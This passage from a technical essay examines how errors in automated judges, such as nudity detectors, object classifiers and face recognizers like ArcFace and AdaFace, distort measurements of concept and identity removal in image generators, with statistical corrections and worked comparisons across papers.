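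The confidence interval should also reflect the grouping of outputs by person and prompt. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, shows a practical way to do this. Its team used GPT-5.4 to classify 65,704 pairs of items from different reviews as similar or not, after checking it on 164 labelled pairs, where its sensitivity was 61 out of 70 and its specificity 91 out of 94. To get an interval, the team resampled the 82 reviewed papers with replacement, drew new values for sensitivity and specificity from their likely ranges, applied the Rogan–Gladen formula, and repeated this 10,000 times. A removal test would resample people instead of papers. However, the procedure does not help when the recognizer's count is zero, because the count in every new sample is also zero.

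### Prediction-powered inference

If people are going to label a random sample of the edited model's outputs anyway, there is a better way to add the recognizer's verdicts. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023, and *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives it in a form that translates to removal as follows:

estimate = H + λ × (M − M′)

H is the share of labelled outputs in which people see the target. M′ is the recognition rate in those same outputs, and M is the rate in the many unlabelled outputs. λ sets how much weight the recognizer gets.

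Suppose people label 300 outputs and see the target in 33, or 11%. The recognizer flags 18 of the 300, or 6%, but only 5% of another 10,000 outputs, so the labelled sample seems to contain slightly more of the target than usual by chance. The estimate falls by that one-point difference to 10% with λ = 1, and stays at the human figure of 11% with λ = 0.

Even a badly biased recognizer doesn't bias this estimate if the 300 outputs are a random sample, because M and M′ then have the same expected value and their difference averages out to zero. A poor recognizer improves the estimate less. In Fiedler's approximation, the best λ is p(1 − p) × J / [q(1 − q)], which shrinks toward zero as J does. For the recognizer with 40% sensitivity in the running example, the best λ is about 0.76. With plenty of machine-scored outputs, the 300 human labels then give about as much precision as 425 would alone,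 compared with about 1,240 at 95% sensitivity. By contrast, the variance of Rogan–Gladen grows with 1/J² as the recognizer weakens.

The method needs a fresh set of labels for each edited model. Lee and colleagues show that the basic version, with λ = 1, becomes biased if the target is more or less common in the labelled sample than in the test, so labels from the original model can't be reused. The method can still be wrong with the right labels. In Fiedler's biology comparison, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8, and the interval did not contain the true value.

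*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) reduces the need for new human labels by using human votes on earlier models to estimate how far an automated judge is likely to be off on a new one. Its test covered 73 models from Chatbot Arena. For capability removal, this approach would reuse labels from earlier edited models. It might work for another edit made with a familiar method, but a new removal method could leave a kind of distortion that none of the earlier models had, and the judge's errors on those models would then be a poor predictor of its errors on the new one.

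Random sampling also conflicts with how people look for failures. A tester who finds a prompt that brings the person back will try more prompts like it, and those outputs no longer represent ordinary use. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) reports that most prediction-powered work on AI evaluation assumes testers choose their samples without regard to earlier results. Extensions for adaptive sampling exist, but a removal test can avoid the problem by estimating the rate only from the random sample and reporting the deliberate search separately.

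## Recognizer errors on the outputs of edited models

Wei and colleagues labelled a sample of edited models' outputs by hand when they chose an object classifier for EMMA. They had three candidates:

- ML-Decoder, a classifier that lists the everyday objects in an image.
- CLIP, a general image-text model that scores how well a caption fits an image. An object counted as present if its score reached 0.265.
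- ShareGPT4V, a vision-language model that writes a long caption, from which the object labels come.

The team removed four objects (bicycle, backpack, cat and fire hydrant) with each of three methods. They drew 50 images at random for each object and method, 600 in all, and labelled the objects in them. They then compared each classifier's list of objects with the human list, using the Jaccard index:

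agreement = number of labels on both lists / number of labels on either list

If a person labels an image "cat, couch" and the classifier returns "cat, couch, television", the agreement is 2/3, or 0.67. Identical lists score 1, and lists with nothing in common score 0.

| Classifier | Original model | After MACE | After UCE | After ESD | Average after an edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-Decoder | 0.970 | 0.681 | 0.653 | 0.698 | 0.678 |
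| CLIP | 0.965 | 0.488 | 0.515 | 0.519 | 0.507 |
| ShareGPT4V | 1.000 | 0.354 | 0.355 | 0.395 | 0.368 |

ShareGPT4V made no errors on the original model's pictures, but it was the worst of the three judges on every edited model's pictures. A team that tested the judges only on the original model's pictures would have picked it.

The size of the drop is harder to interpret. The original model received only prompts that name the object, while the edited models also received prompts that describe it without naming it. "An image of a cat" tends to produce one clear cat, but a long description may produce a busier or stranger scene, so some of the drop might have appeared without any edit. Labeling the original model's pictures for the descriptive prompts as well would separate the two causes. The comparison among the three classifiers on edited models does not have this problem, since they all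 judged the same images.

The index also covers every object in the picture, while a removal test concerns only the target. Suppose an image shows a cat on a couch and the target is "cat". A classifier that reports only "couch" and one that reports only "cat" both score 0.5, although only the second has found the target. So 0.678 cannot be converted into the sensitivity and specificity that the correction formula requires. If an image contains no listed object, a single wrong label reduces its score to 0. Such images could be common after MACE, which the team set up to replace each object with "sky".

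Wei and colleagues report this check only for objects. Their logo detector found the requested logo in just 43% of the original model's images, even when the prompt named the brand. Without labels, nobody can tell how many of the remaining images lacked the logo and how many contained one that the detector missed.

### Misses and false alarms on the original model

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, tested the usual recognizers on real images and on images generated by the original Stable Diffusion. The table shows the results for the generated images, which are more like those in a removal test. Half of them contained the target, so the specificities can be calculated from the published accuracy and recall. J is again sensitivity plus specificity minus 1.

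| Recognizer | Target | Sensitivity | Specificity | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | Nudity | 56.9% | 99.8% | 0.57 |
| Q16 | Nudity | 5.8% | 99.2% | 0.05 |
| CLIP, choosing between "nude" and "properly dressed" | Nudity | 99.4% | 56.4% | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50 | Parachute | 70.2% | 99.9% | 0.70 |
| ResNet-50 | Church | 75.8% | 100% | 0.76 |

Q16 is a classifier built on CLIP that labels images as harmful or safe in general. Its labels are almost no help in telling whether a generated image contains nudity (J = 0.05). It did better on real images, with a sensitivity of 39% on the set that NudeNet's developers collected and 23% on a sample of Stable Diffusion's training images.

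NudeNet and the CLIP test have almost the same J but make opposite errors. If an edited model still showed nudity in 10% of its outputs and these error rates carried over, Q16 would flag 1.3% of the outputs, NudeNet 5.9% and the CLIP test 49%. A developer could therefore claim near-perfect removal by choosing Q16, even though a critic using the CLIP test could call the same edit a failure.

Liu and colleagues also audited NudeNet by hand. From each of their three sources, they picked 300 images with clearly visible nudity, along with harmless counterparts. They compared NudeNet's output with what they saw for six categories of exposed body part, which makes 1,800 decisions per source. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

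| Source of images | Nude images with at least one body part detected | Missed body parts | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector's own dataset | 68.0% | 379 | 2 |
| Stable Diffusion's training data | 58.0% | 446 | 2 |
| The original Stable Diffusion's output | 73.3% | 215 | 13 |

The reported miss rates of 12% to 25% are too low because their denominator is all 1,800 decisions, including those about body parts that the image does not show. If the average image showed two of the six body parts, NudeNet missed 215 of the 600 visible parts in the generated images, or 36%.

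For a removal test, the share of nude images with at least one detection is more useful, since most papers count an image as a failure if the detector finds anything. By that measure, NudeNet caught 73% of the generated pictures in the audit, compared with 57% in the larger test. The audit's rate is higher because it used only obvious cases, an example of what medical testing calls spectrum bias, but NudeNet still missed about a quarter of them.

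None of these images came from an edited model. Liu and colleagues trained a replacement classifier, also without images from an edited model. It reached 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity for nudity on generated pictures, but those test pictures came from the original model, as did 32,000 of its training pictures. It may do much worse on the partly covered or blurred figures that an edit can leave behind.

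### False alarms after an edit

According to the audit, NudeNet misses nudity but raises negligible false alarms. Xiang and colleagues found the reverse on their own edited model, VisualErase. They attacked it in 118 cases, searching for prompts that would make it produce the target again. NudeNet flagged 36 cases (31%). A stricter protocol, which counts an image only if someone could recognize explicit nudity in it, flagged none.

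The team shows eight of the images NudeNet flagged. They include blur that looks like censorship, bare male torsos, covered people, body-like textures, armour and puppets. At the 0.24% per-image false-alarm rate from Liu and colleagues' test, 118 cases with two images each should produce fewer than one false alarm.

Both results can be right, because the two studies used different kinds of images without nudity. Liu and colleagues used ordinary pictures of clothed people. The edit by Xiang and colleagues trains the model to put clothes on nude figures, and the edited model sometimes produces a blurred patch where the body would have been. An edit can therefore lower a detector's specificity as well as its sensitivity, because the edited model can produce many images that resemble nudity but contain none, which the original model rarely produces.

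This makes error rates from the original model misleading. Treating each case as a single image and correcting the 31% with Liu and colleagues' figures for NudeNet gives an estimated true rate of 53%. The correction raises the estimate because it assumes that NudeNet misses many nude images and hardly ever flags an image wrongly. If the stricter protocol is right, the correction should have lowered the estimate to nearly zero.

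The protocol mainly uses LlavaGuard, a vision-language model that other researchers fine-tuned to assess image safety. LlavaGuard answers two questions about each image, one on whether explicit anatomy is recognizable and one on the composition as a whole. The protocol scores each answer by how much more likely LlavaGuard is to say "yes" than "no". An image counts as nudity only if both scores pass a cutoff and either the anatomy score is especially high or NudeNet's confidence is at least 0.70. The evaluator receives no information about which model or attack produced an image.

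Xiang and colleagues set the cutoffs with 83 hand-labelled images. On those images, the rule caught 15 of 19 positives and flagged none of the 64 negatives. These figures somewhat overstate the rule's accuracy because they come from the same images used to choose the cutoffs. With only 19 positives, the 95% interval for the sensitivity is also wide, from about 54% to 94%.

If the rule works about as well on these outputs as on the calibration images, its misses cannot explain the gap between 36 and zero. Even at a sensitivity of 54%, zero flags in 118 cases put the upper limit on the true rate at about 4.7%, far below 31%.

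Part of the gap comes from different definitions. The stricter protocol counts clothing, cropping, mosaics and strong blur as successful removal, and excludes male chests, one of the six categories in Liu and colleagues' audit. That suits testing whether the model can still draw explicit anatomy, but a company that wants no sexualized pictures of any kind might reasonably count a blurred nude as a failure.

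The choice of judge also affects how VisualErase compares with its rivals:

| Method | Prompt-search attack, NudeNet | Prompt-search attack, stricter protocol | Text-free attack, NudeNet | Text-free attack, stricter protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 13.4% | 0.0% | 73.7% | 47.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 23.2% | 0.7% | 92.4% | 44.9% |
| STEREO | 25.4% | 0.0% | 97.5% | 47.5% |
| VisualErase | 30.5% | 0.0% | 19.5% | 0.0% |

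Under the prompt-search attack, VisualErase ranks last of these four according to NudeNet but ties for first according to the stricter protocol. The published percentages imply that SalUn and AdvUnlearn faced 142 cases instead of 118, so small gaps mean little. Under an attack that bypasses the text prompt, VisualErase clearly outperforms the other three according to either judge. The paper's main claim, that VisualErase resists text-free recovery better than earlier methods, therefore does not depend on the choice of judge.

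Object classifiers also produce false positives. Xiang and colleagues tried to remove the tench, a freshwater fish and an ImageNet category, from a model. The classifier kept reporting a tench in fishing scenes, blurred objects and pictures of generic fish. The team decided the numbers were not worth publishing and showed example images instead.

Farashah and colleagues ran into false alarms when they moved their edited text encoders to FLUX.1-dev, a newer image generator. On one set of attack prompts, Ring-A-Bell, NudeNet still flagged 48% of the outputs. The team looked at some of the flagged images from its tests and saw clothed people, with detections on the upper chest, midriff and shoulders. They then had LlavaGuard rate the same images, counting those it called unsafe because of nudity or sexual content:

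| Attack prompts | Original, NudeNet | Original, LlavaGuard | Edited, NudeNet | Edited, LlavaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | 67.9% | 11.5% | 12.2% | 0.3% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 72.2% | 46.8% | 48.1% | 16.5% |
| P4D | 58.7% | 20.7% | 13.2% | 0.8% |

LlavaGuard gives lower rates than NudeNet for both models, but not by the same proportion. On Ring-A-Bell, the edit reduced detections by a third when NudeNet was the judge and by two-thirds when LlavaGuard was. The choice of judge therefore affects the measured relative improvement as well as the absolute rates.

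The team suggests that FLUX's realistic skin texture triggers false alarms in NudeNet. That is plausible, but LlavaGuard may also contribute to the gap, because it rates images against a safety policy and may pass some nudity as acceptable, for example in a painting. The paper reports no human labels for these images, so it cannot show how much of the gap comes from NudeNet's false alarms and how much from LlavaGuard's misses. The Ring-A-Bell percentages are consistent with a set of only 79 images per model, which one person could label in a few minutes.

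### One model, four scores

Three of these papers tested the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the removal method ESD on the MMA attack prompts. Their scores are far apart:

| Paper and judge | Original model | After ESD |
|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues, stricter protocol | 34.8% | 0.7% |
| Kil and colleagues, vision-language model Qwen3-VL | 63.8% | 23.9% |
| Xiang and colleagues, NudeNet at 0.45 | 70.9% | 13.1% |
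| Farashah and colleagues, NudeNet at 0.45 | 93.2% | 45.6% |

The second row comes from *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026). Each team generated its own images and may have used a different version of ESD, so differences between the judges do not explain the whole spread in scores. But all three papers used the same public release of the original model, and its score ranges from 35% to 93%.

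Scores from different papers don't match partly because the papers use different confidence thresholds. A lower threshold catches more real nudity but also wrongly flags more shoulders and armour. Farashah and colleagues used thresholds of 0.45 and 0.6, while Xiang and colleagues used 0.70 as part of their stricter rule. A detection with a confidence of 0.5 therefore counts as a failed removal at a threshold of 0.45 but not at 0.6.

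However, the threshold cannot explain the difference between the last two rows. Both teams used NudeNet at 0.45 on the same public model and the same family of prompts, but their results for the original model differ by 22 points. The teams may have counted different body parts, used different releases of NudeNet or generated the images with different settings, but the published results do not show the cause.

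### The case for keeping the old detector

Farashah and colleagues concede that LlavaGuard was the more appropriate judge for the FLUX images, but they kept NudeNet for their main results so that readers could compare them with earlier work. This is reasonable, because years of removal papers report NudeNet scores, and results from a new judge could not be compared with them. NudeNet's faults are also familiar, so readers can more easily allow for them.

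The 22-point gap weakens the argument considerably. NudeNet scores from two papers are comparable only if both papers used the same release, threshold, list of body parts, prompts and generation settings.

Within one paper, these things are usually the same for every method, so comparisons are safer. But the detector's false-alarm rate can still differ between methods. A method that replaces a nude figure with a clothed one will trigger few false alarms, while one that leaves a skin-coloured blur will trigger many, although neither picture shows explicit anatomy.

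NudeNet is probably best used as a second score alongside a better-checked one, with its settings stated in full. Xiang and colleagues do this in their appendix, and readers can see their method's rank change only because they published both sets of numbers.

### Whether vision-language judges are better

Kil and colleagues argue most directly for replacing the old detectors. They use Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, to label each image safe, partial, full or not relevant. "Full" means a clear violation, and "not relevant" covers images that no longer show the requested scene, for instance because no recognizable person remains.

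The fourth label, "not relevant", fixes a weakness of yes-or-no detectors. When Kil and colleagues tested the removal method RECE on Ring-A-Bell prompts, Qwen3-VL labeled none of the images as full violations, but it labeled 46% as not relevant. They also scored outputs with NudeNet and Q16, and report that both frequently classify meaningless noise from a collapsed model as safe.

To see whether Qwen3-VL agrees with people, they collected 1,662 judgments from 20 participants on 400 items, using the same four labels. The published agreement covers 328 of these items and eight kinds of content:

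| Content | Items | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 43 | 93.0% |
| Violence | 40 | 90.0% |
| Illegal activity | 43 | 88.4% |
| Self-harm | 39 | 82.1% |
| Disturbing | 39 | 82.1% |
| Hate | 42 | 78.6% |
| Shocking | 42 | 76.2% |
| Harassment | 40 | 70.0% |
| All | 328 | 82.6% |

Agreement is high where the content is easy to see and lower for harassment and hate, where people may disagree about what a picture means. If the other 72 items were left out because the participants could not agree on them, the figures cover only the easier cases.

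The 93.0% agreement for nudity represents 40 of 43 items, with a 95% interval from about 81% to 99%. This is encouraging, but agreement counts misses and false alarms together. If only six of the 43 items showed nudity, three errors could mean that the judge missed half of them. Showing that Qwen3-VL beats NudeNet would also require comparing both with human judgments on the same items.

Kil and colleagues count both "safe" and "partial" images toward their headline safety rate, so an image with some of the unwanted content counts as a success. A developer who must certify that a capability is gone should want "partial" images counted as failures, or at least reported separately from "safe" ones.

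The other evidence on vision-language judges is mixed. In Wei and colleagues' check, the vision-language model ShareGPT4V matched people's judgments far less often than the specialized classifier ML-Decoder did. ShareGPT4V is an older model and had to write an open-ended caption, so a newer one might do much better if asked directly whether the image contains a cat. But on MMA prompts, Qwen3-VL put the original Stable Diffusion at 64%, while Xiang and colleagues' stricter protocol, which also relies on a vision-language model, put it at 35%. The model, the question and the cutoff all affect the verdict, so each combination needs its own check against people's judgments.

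Xiang and colleagues and Farashah and colleagues also had a conflict of interest. Each team introduced a new judge while testing its own removal method, and in both cases the new judge made the method look better. Both teams were open about this and published the NudeNet scores too. But people tend to inspect a detector's verdicts more closely when those verdicts are unfavourable, and both teams closely examined only images that NudeNet had flagged, so they could not find any that it had missed.

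I would therefore trust a recent vision-language judge over NudeNet to dismiss a false alarm, such as a clothed person with bare shoulders. There is much less evidence that it catches the nudity an edit leaves behind, and missing that nudity is the error that matters most when certifying a removal. The most direct count comes from Xiang and colleagues' calibration set, where their rule missed four of 19 cases of nudity.

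## Disagreement among face recognizers and judges that share the model's parts

Face recognizers are easier to compare than nudity detectors, because several good ones are public and anyone can run them on the same images. They often give different counts of how many faces still show the person. Some are also part of the generator or removal method they are used to judge.

### How face recognizers differ

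Four recognizers recur in this research: CosFace (2018), ArcFace (2019), CurricularFace (2020) and AdaFace (2022). All four turn a face into an embedding, and they learn to do so in much the same way. The network sees photographs labelled by person and has to pick the right name for each one out of tens of thousands. Every name has its own list of numbers, and a name's score is the cosine of the angle θ between that list and the photograph's embedding. During training, the program puts the right name at a disadvantage, which forces the network to pull photographs of one person closer together than it otherwise would. CosFace and ArcFace do this differently:

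CosFace: score of the right name = cos θ − 0.35

ArcFace: score of the right name = cos(θ + 0.5), with angles in radians

At an angle of 40 degrees, the plain cosine is 0.77. CosFace lowers it to 0.42 and ArcFace to 0.36. CurricularFace keeps ArcFace's rule but also gives more weight, as training goes on, to the wrong names most easily confused with the right one. AdaFace varies the size of the reduction with the quality of the photograph, so that training gives less weight to faces too blurred for anyone to identify.

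The networks also differ in size and training data. *How Private is Private?* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a 100-layer ArcFace network and 50-layer CosFace and AdaFace networks. (This first author is not the Wei who led the EMMA benchmark.) The CosFace network was trained on Glint360K, which has 17 million photographs of 360,000 people, and the AdaFace network on MS1MV2, which has 5.8 million photographs of 85,000 people. The ArcFace network was trained on MS1MV3. MS1MV2 and MS1MV3 are cleaned-up versions of MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of celebrity photographs that Microsoft gathered from the web.

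ArcFace is a training method, so two papers that report ArcFace results may have used different networks. If an ArcFace network and an AdaFace network disagree, the cause may be the training rule, the training photographs or the network size.

### Twelve methods and three judges

Wei and colleagues studied de-identification, the altering of a photograph so that recognizers no longer match it to the person. They applied 12 methods to 99,928 photographs of 2,069 people. Five methods add noise designed to mislead recognizers. Five use generative adversarial networks (an older kind of image generator) to repaint some or all of the face, and two use diffusion models.

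The photographs came from four public collections totaling about 69.6 million images. The team discarded blurred images and those without exactly one face, enlarged small ones with face-restoration software, and picked people so that genders and ethnic groups were more evenly represented. A detector located each face once, in the original photograph, and the team reused that position for the altered copy, so a method could not score better by making faces undetectable, as it can in many removal tests.

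The team set the thresholds by comparing 3 million pairs of photographs of different people. They chose the similarities at which 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 of these pairs would wrongly match, for each recognizer and for the average of the three. An altered face counted as hidden if its similarity to its own original was below the threshold. The share of faces that a recognizer still matched corresponds to the recognition rate in a removal test.

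For TIP-IM, one of the methods that add noise, the team published separate results for two of the recognizers. The shares of faces still recognized were:

| False match rate | ArcFace | AdaFace | Average of all three recognizers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7.0% | 24.1% | 14.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.0% | 13.2% | 7.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.3% | 6.7% | 3.3% |

At a false match rate of 1 in 100, ArcFace still verified 7.0% of the faces and AdaFace still verified 24.1%, so a paper that relied on ArcFace would have reported less than a third as many recognizable faces as one that relied on AdaFace. Chance cannot explain the gap, because the standard error of either figure would be below one percentage point even if each of the 2,069 people counted as a single observation. AdaFace must have matched at least 17,000 photographs that ArcFace did not.

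AdaFace at its strictest setting matched about as many faces as ArcFace at its loosest, so switching recognizers made about as much difference as changing the false match rate a hundredfold.

Wei and colleagues report that AdaFace was generally the hardest of the three to escape. One plausible reason is that noise computed to mislead certain recognizers works best on those recognizers and others like them. Another is that AdaFace's training takes image quality into account, which may help it recognize faces in noisy pictures. The study cannot separate these explanations because the networks also differ in size and training photographs.

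Yet the three recognizers ranked the 12 methods almost identically. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are the same, was 1.000 for one pair of recognizers and 0.965 for each of the other two. With 12 methods, swapping five pairs of neighbours would give a correlation of 0.965. One recognizer can thus rank methods well and still be far off about how many faces remain recognizable. The ranking may be enough for a researcher who only wants to know which method is best, but someone certifying a removal needs to know how many faces can still be recognized.

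The high correlations are also less impressive because the methods differed so widely. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, three methods hid at least 93% of the faces and the other nine hid at most 27%. Any decent recognizer would separate those two groups. Removal papers often compare methods that are much closer, such as *GRACE* at 2.16% and MACE at 1.97%. A second recognizer could easily reverse their order.

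### How the threshold changes the result

How much a stricter false match rate lowers the share of faces still recognized depends on the method, as these results for the average of the three recognizers show:

| Method | Still recognized at 1 in 100 | At 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI-DIM | 14.1% | 6.5% | 2.9% |
| TIP-IM | 14.4% | 7.0% | 3.3% |
| CIAGAN | 16.1% | 4.1% | 1.3% |
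| Chameleon | 81.2% | 73.0% | 64.9% |
| MI-FGSM | 92.3% | 92.0% | 91.6% |
| WeakenDiff | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.2% |

CIAGAN, which replaces the whole face, has the highest rate of the top three at the loosest threshold and the lowest at the two stricter ones. Changing the threshold alone cuts its rate by a factor of twelve. MI-FGSM's rate hardly changes, so the roughly 8% of faces it hides must score well below all three thresholds, and nearly all the others must score above them.

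The average similarity would not have shown how few faces WeakenDiff hid. MI-FGSM's altered faces had an average similarity of 0.73 to their originals and WeakenDiff's had 0.56, so WeakenDiff changed the embeddings more on average. But it rarely changed them enough to cross a threshold, and at the 1 in 1,000 threshold it hid 0.1% of the faces, compared with 8.0% for MI-FGSM.

The levels in this study may also be too high for people who were not in the recognizers' training data. The CosFace and AdaFace networks learned from two of the study's four source collections, Glint360K and MS1MV2, and ArcFace learned from a close relative of MS1MV2. A recognizer can probably identify an altered face more easily if that person was in its training data. It should also be better at telling apart two people it was trained on, so a threshold that lets 1 in 100 of these pairs match may let more pairs match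 when the people are new to it. Both effects matter for private individuals, who are unlikely to be in a celebrity collection.

### From altered photographs to edited generators

Researchers use the same recognizers to test edited generators, and they have to choose a threshold for those tests as well. A team that reports one recognizer's rate should therefore expect another recognizer to give a different rate. But the team can't assume the gap will be the same size as the one between 7.0% and 24.1%.

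In de-identification, the recognizer compares an altered photograph with its original, which has the same pose, lighting and expression. In a removal test, it compares a new picture with other photographs of the person. Similarities are therefore lower even before the edit, and a remaining likeness can more easily fall below the threshold.

TIP-IM is also an unusual case because it adds noise meant to mislead recognizers, and most people in a small rating test still saw the same person in its images. An edited generator normally draws a different face. CIAGAN is closer to that, but the study reports separate ArcFace and AdaFace rates only for TIP-IM.

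### When the generator is built on its judge

Arc2Face generates images of a person's face from their ArcFace embedding. It pads the embedding's 512 numbers with zeros to a length of 768 and inserts them in place of one word in a fixed prompt. If ArcFace also judges the edited model, the test uses the same representation that controls the generator. An edit might then shift the output's ArcFace embedding even though other recognizers, or people, still identify the face.

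Cancino Estrada, Díaz Lupone and colleagues (2026), in *PIU*, checked for this problem. Their method adapts the formula of the older removal method ESD. Where ESD has the model's noise estimate for an empty prompt, PIU uses its estimate for another person, the anchor:

new E(target) = E(anchor) − η × [E(target) − E(anchor)]

A second part of the training objective keeps the estimates for other people close to the original model's. For each of the 50 people removed, the team started again from the original Arc2Face and retrained about 4% of its parameters.

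ArcFace had several roles besides supplying the input. The CelebA-HQ photographs came without names, so the team used ArcFace to sort 27,996 of them into 9,683 presumed identities. They also chose each anchor by its ArcFace similarity to the removed person, aiming for about 0.2. The main test used ArcFace to compare the generated faces with the average embedding of the removed person's photographs.

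For the second test, the team replaced ArcFace with AdaFace:

| Method | Similarity to removed person, ArcFace | Same, AdaFace | Similarity for retained people, ArcFace | Same, AdaFace | SRK, ArcFace | SRK, AdaFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SISS | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| UCE | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| WID | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 49.28 | 49.60 |
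| PIU | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 88.96 | 92.64 |

SRK stands for Selective Removal and Keep. It divides the share of retained people's images that the recognizer assigns to the right person by the share of the removed person's images that it still assigns to them, after adding 0.01 to the latter:

SRK = share correct for retained people / (share recognized for the removed person + 0.01)

A perfect edit scores 100 and the original model scores 0.99. The score is extremely sensitive when the removed person is rarely recognized. If the recognizer correctly identifies 98% of the images of retained people, SRK is 98 when it recognizes none of the removed person's 25 images and about 20 when it recognizes one. The difference between 88.96 and 92.64 could come from two or three images out of 1,250, so PIU's higher score with AdaFace means little.

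The similarities are more informative. AdaFace gave PIU's outputs the same low similarity to the removed person as ArcFace did, and nearly the same high similarity for retained people. This is good evidence that the edit did more than move the faces in ArcFace's representation, because otherwise AdaFace should have found the removed person more often.

However, some similarity to the removed people remained under both recognizers. The anchors had an ArcFace similarity of about 0.2 to the removed people, but the generated faces averaged 0.31, so they resembled the removed person more than the anchor did. That average is also more than twice the ArcFace threshold of 0.1465 in *The Nearest Target Is the Wrong One*, the August 2026 study of Arc2Face, although the threshold may not transfer exactly if the two studies used different ArcFace networks. SRK does not show this remaining similarity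 because it only identifies whose average embedding is closest.

Re-testing with a second recognizer, AdaFace, also would not correct mistakes ArcFace made when it sorted the photographs by person. When Cancino Estrada and colleagues looked for anchors with a similarity of 0.4 or 0.5, they sometimes got the same person again, because ArcFace had split that person's photographs into two groups.

*The Nearest Target Is the Wrong One* similarly uses AdaFace, with its own threshold for a 1% false match rate, on the same images that ArcFace had judged. When the substitute was the nearest lookalike, AdaFace recognized the removed person in 49.5% of images and ArcFace in 51.9%. With the middle-ranked substitute, the rates were 1.9% for AdaFace and 2.6% for ArcFace, and with the least similar one, both were zero.

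The agreement is less close for individual people. Across the study's 120 combinations of a removed person and a way of choosing the substitute, the two recognizers' rates had a correlation of 0.94 and differed by 4.6 points on average. But both rates were zero in 84 of those combinations, which lowers the average difference. In the other 36, the rates differed by about 15 points on average, which is the more relevant figure for someone who wants to know whether their own face is gone from the model.

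AdaFace recognized slightly fewer faces than ArcFace in this study but many more in the de-identification test, so no fixed correction can convert one recognizer's rate into the other's.

The Arc2Face results are probably closer because the generator's only information about a person is the ArcFace embedding, and PIU's training objective never scores a finished picture with a recognizer. Training therefore does not directly reward details that mislead ArcFace in particular, whereas TIP-IM searches for noise with that effect.

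Evidence for PIU itself is still thin. *The Nearest Target Is the Wrong One* reports an attempt to reproduce it from the published settings, before official code was available, that found no version that both removed the target and kept other people. The paper acknowledges that the reimplementation may have been at fault.

Some papers judge objects and styles with CLIP, which also supplies Stable Diffusion's text encoder. A CLIP judge may therefore share some of the generator's blind spots, so a different kind of classifier would be a useful second check.

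### Recognizers in the training loss

The risk is greater when training directly rewards the model for lowering a recognizer's score. Training then favors any change that lowers that score, whether or not it makes the person harder for other recognizers or people to identify.

*Generative Unlearning for Any Identity* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2024) presents GUIDE, a method for removing a person from EG3D, a generator that can draw a face from different angles. GUIDE's code uses ArcFace to compute an identity loss, the part of the training objective that measures whether two faces show the same person. The code lists a CurricularFace network separately, apparently for testing.

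Two later methods for EG3D also use CurricularFace as their judge. *SUGAR* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) builds on GUIDE's loss but learns a separate substitute for each removed person. *LEGATO* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) leaves the generator's weights unchanged and trains small added layers that gradually change its internal signals.

| Method | Recognizer inside the method | Recognizer in the test |
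|---|---|---|
| GUIDE | ArcFace, in the training loss | CurricularFace |
| SUGAR | Probably ArcFace, since its loss builds on GUIDE's | CurricularFace |
| LEGATO | Possibly ArcFace, since it follows GUIDE's set-up | CurricularFace |
| PIU | ArcFace, as input and for choosing the anchor | ArcFace, then AdaFace |
| Adapter in *The Nearest Target Is the Wrong One* | ArcFace, as input, in the training loss and for choosing the substitute | ArcFace, then AdaFace |

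The adapter's loss compares ArcFace embeddings before Arc2Face draws anything, so it too never scores a finished picture.

GUIDE sensibly uses different recognizers for training and testing. However, CurricularFace builds on ArcFace and uses the same angular rule, and the public versions of both were commonly trained on MS-Celeb-1M. A test with CurricularFace would expose an edit that misleads only one particular ArcFace network, but it is less likely to expose one that exploits a weakness the whole family shares.

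A de-identification method can fail against recognizers it was not designed for. DiffAM changes a face's makeup to mislead recognizers, and was trained using IRSE50, IR152, MobileFace and FaceNet. Wei and colleagues tested its output with ArcFace, CosFace and AdaFace. At a false match rate of 1 in 100, the three together still matched 99.9% of the faces. They say this is because changes tuned to the four training recognizers transfer imperfectly to modern ones.

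Recognizers also keep improving after a developer releases a model. Someone with the weights can generate pictures years later and check them with a recognizer that did not exist at the time of the test. Wei and colleagues therefore warn against treating their privacy score as a guarantee against future recognizers.

A second problem with the three papers on EG3D is that they report average similarity without a threshold. After SUGAR removed 50 people, the faces generated for them had an average similarity of 0.24 to the original model's output. For people SUGAR was supposed to keep, the average was between 0.35 and 0.46, depending on where the test faces came from. The edit affected the removed people more, but these averages do not measure how many faces a recognizer would still match. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that no clear threshold exists and supplement the scores with a test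 on people.

Similarity levels may not be comparable across papers even when the papers use the same recognizer. After removing one person, Nguyen and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.28 for GUIDE, while Chen and colleagues measured between 0.02 and 0.10, depending on the source of the face. Both teams used CurricularFace, so the difference must come from something else, such as the choice of people or the training settings.

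Besides a recognizer, a judge can share photographs with the method. In their test on people from CelebA-HQ, Chen and colleagues measured similarity on the photograph used for the edit, where LEGATO scored 0.00 and GUIDE scored 0.02. On other photographs of the same people, the scores rose to 0.18 and 0.23. Testing on the photograph used for the edit thus makes the removal look more complete than it is, even with an independent recognizer. *The Nearest Target Is the Wrong One* avoids this by using separate photographs for the final test.

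### Why agreement can be weak evidence

When two recognizers disagree about an image, at least one of them is wrong, but they can also agree and both be wrong. Their agreement is reassuring only to the extent that they would make different mistakes.

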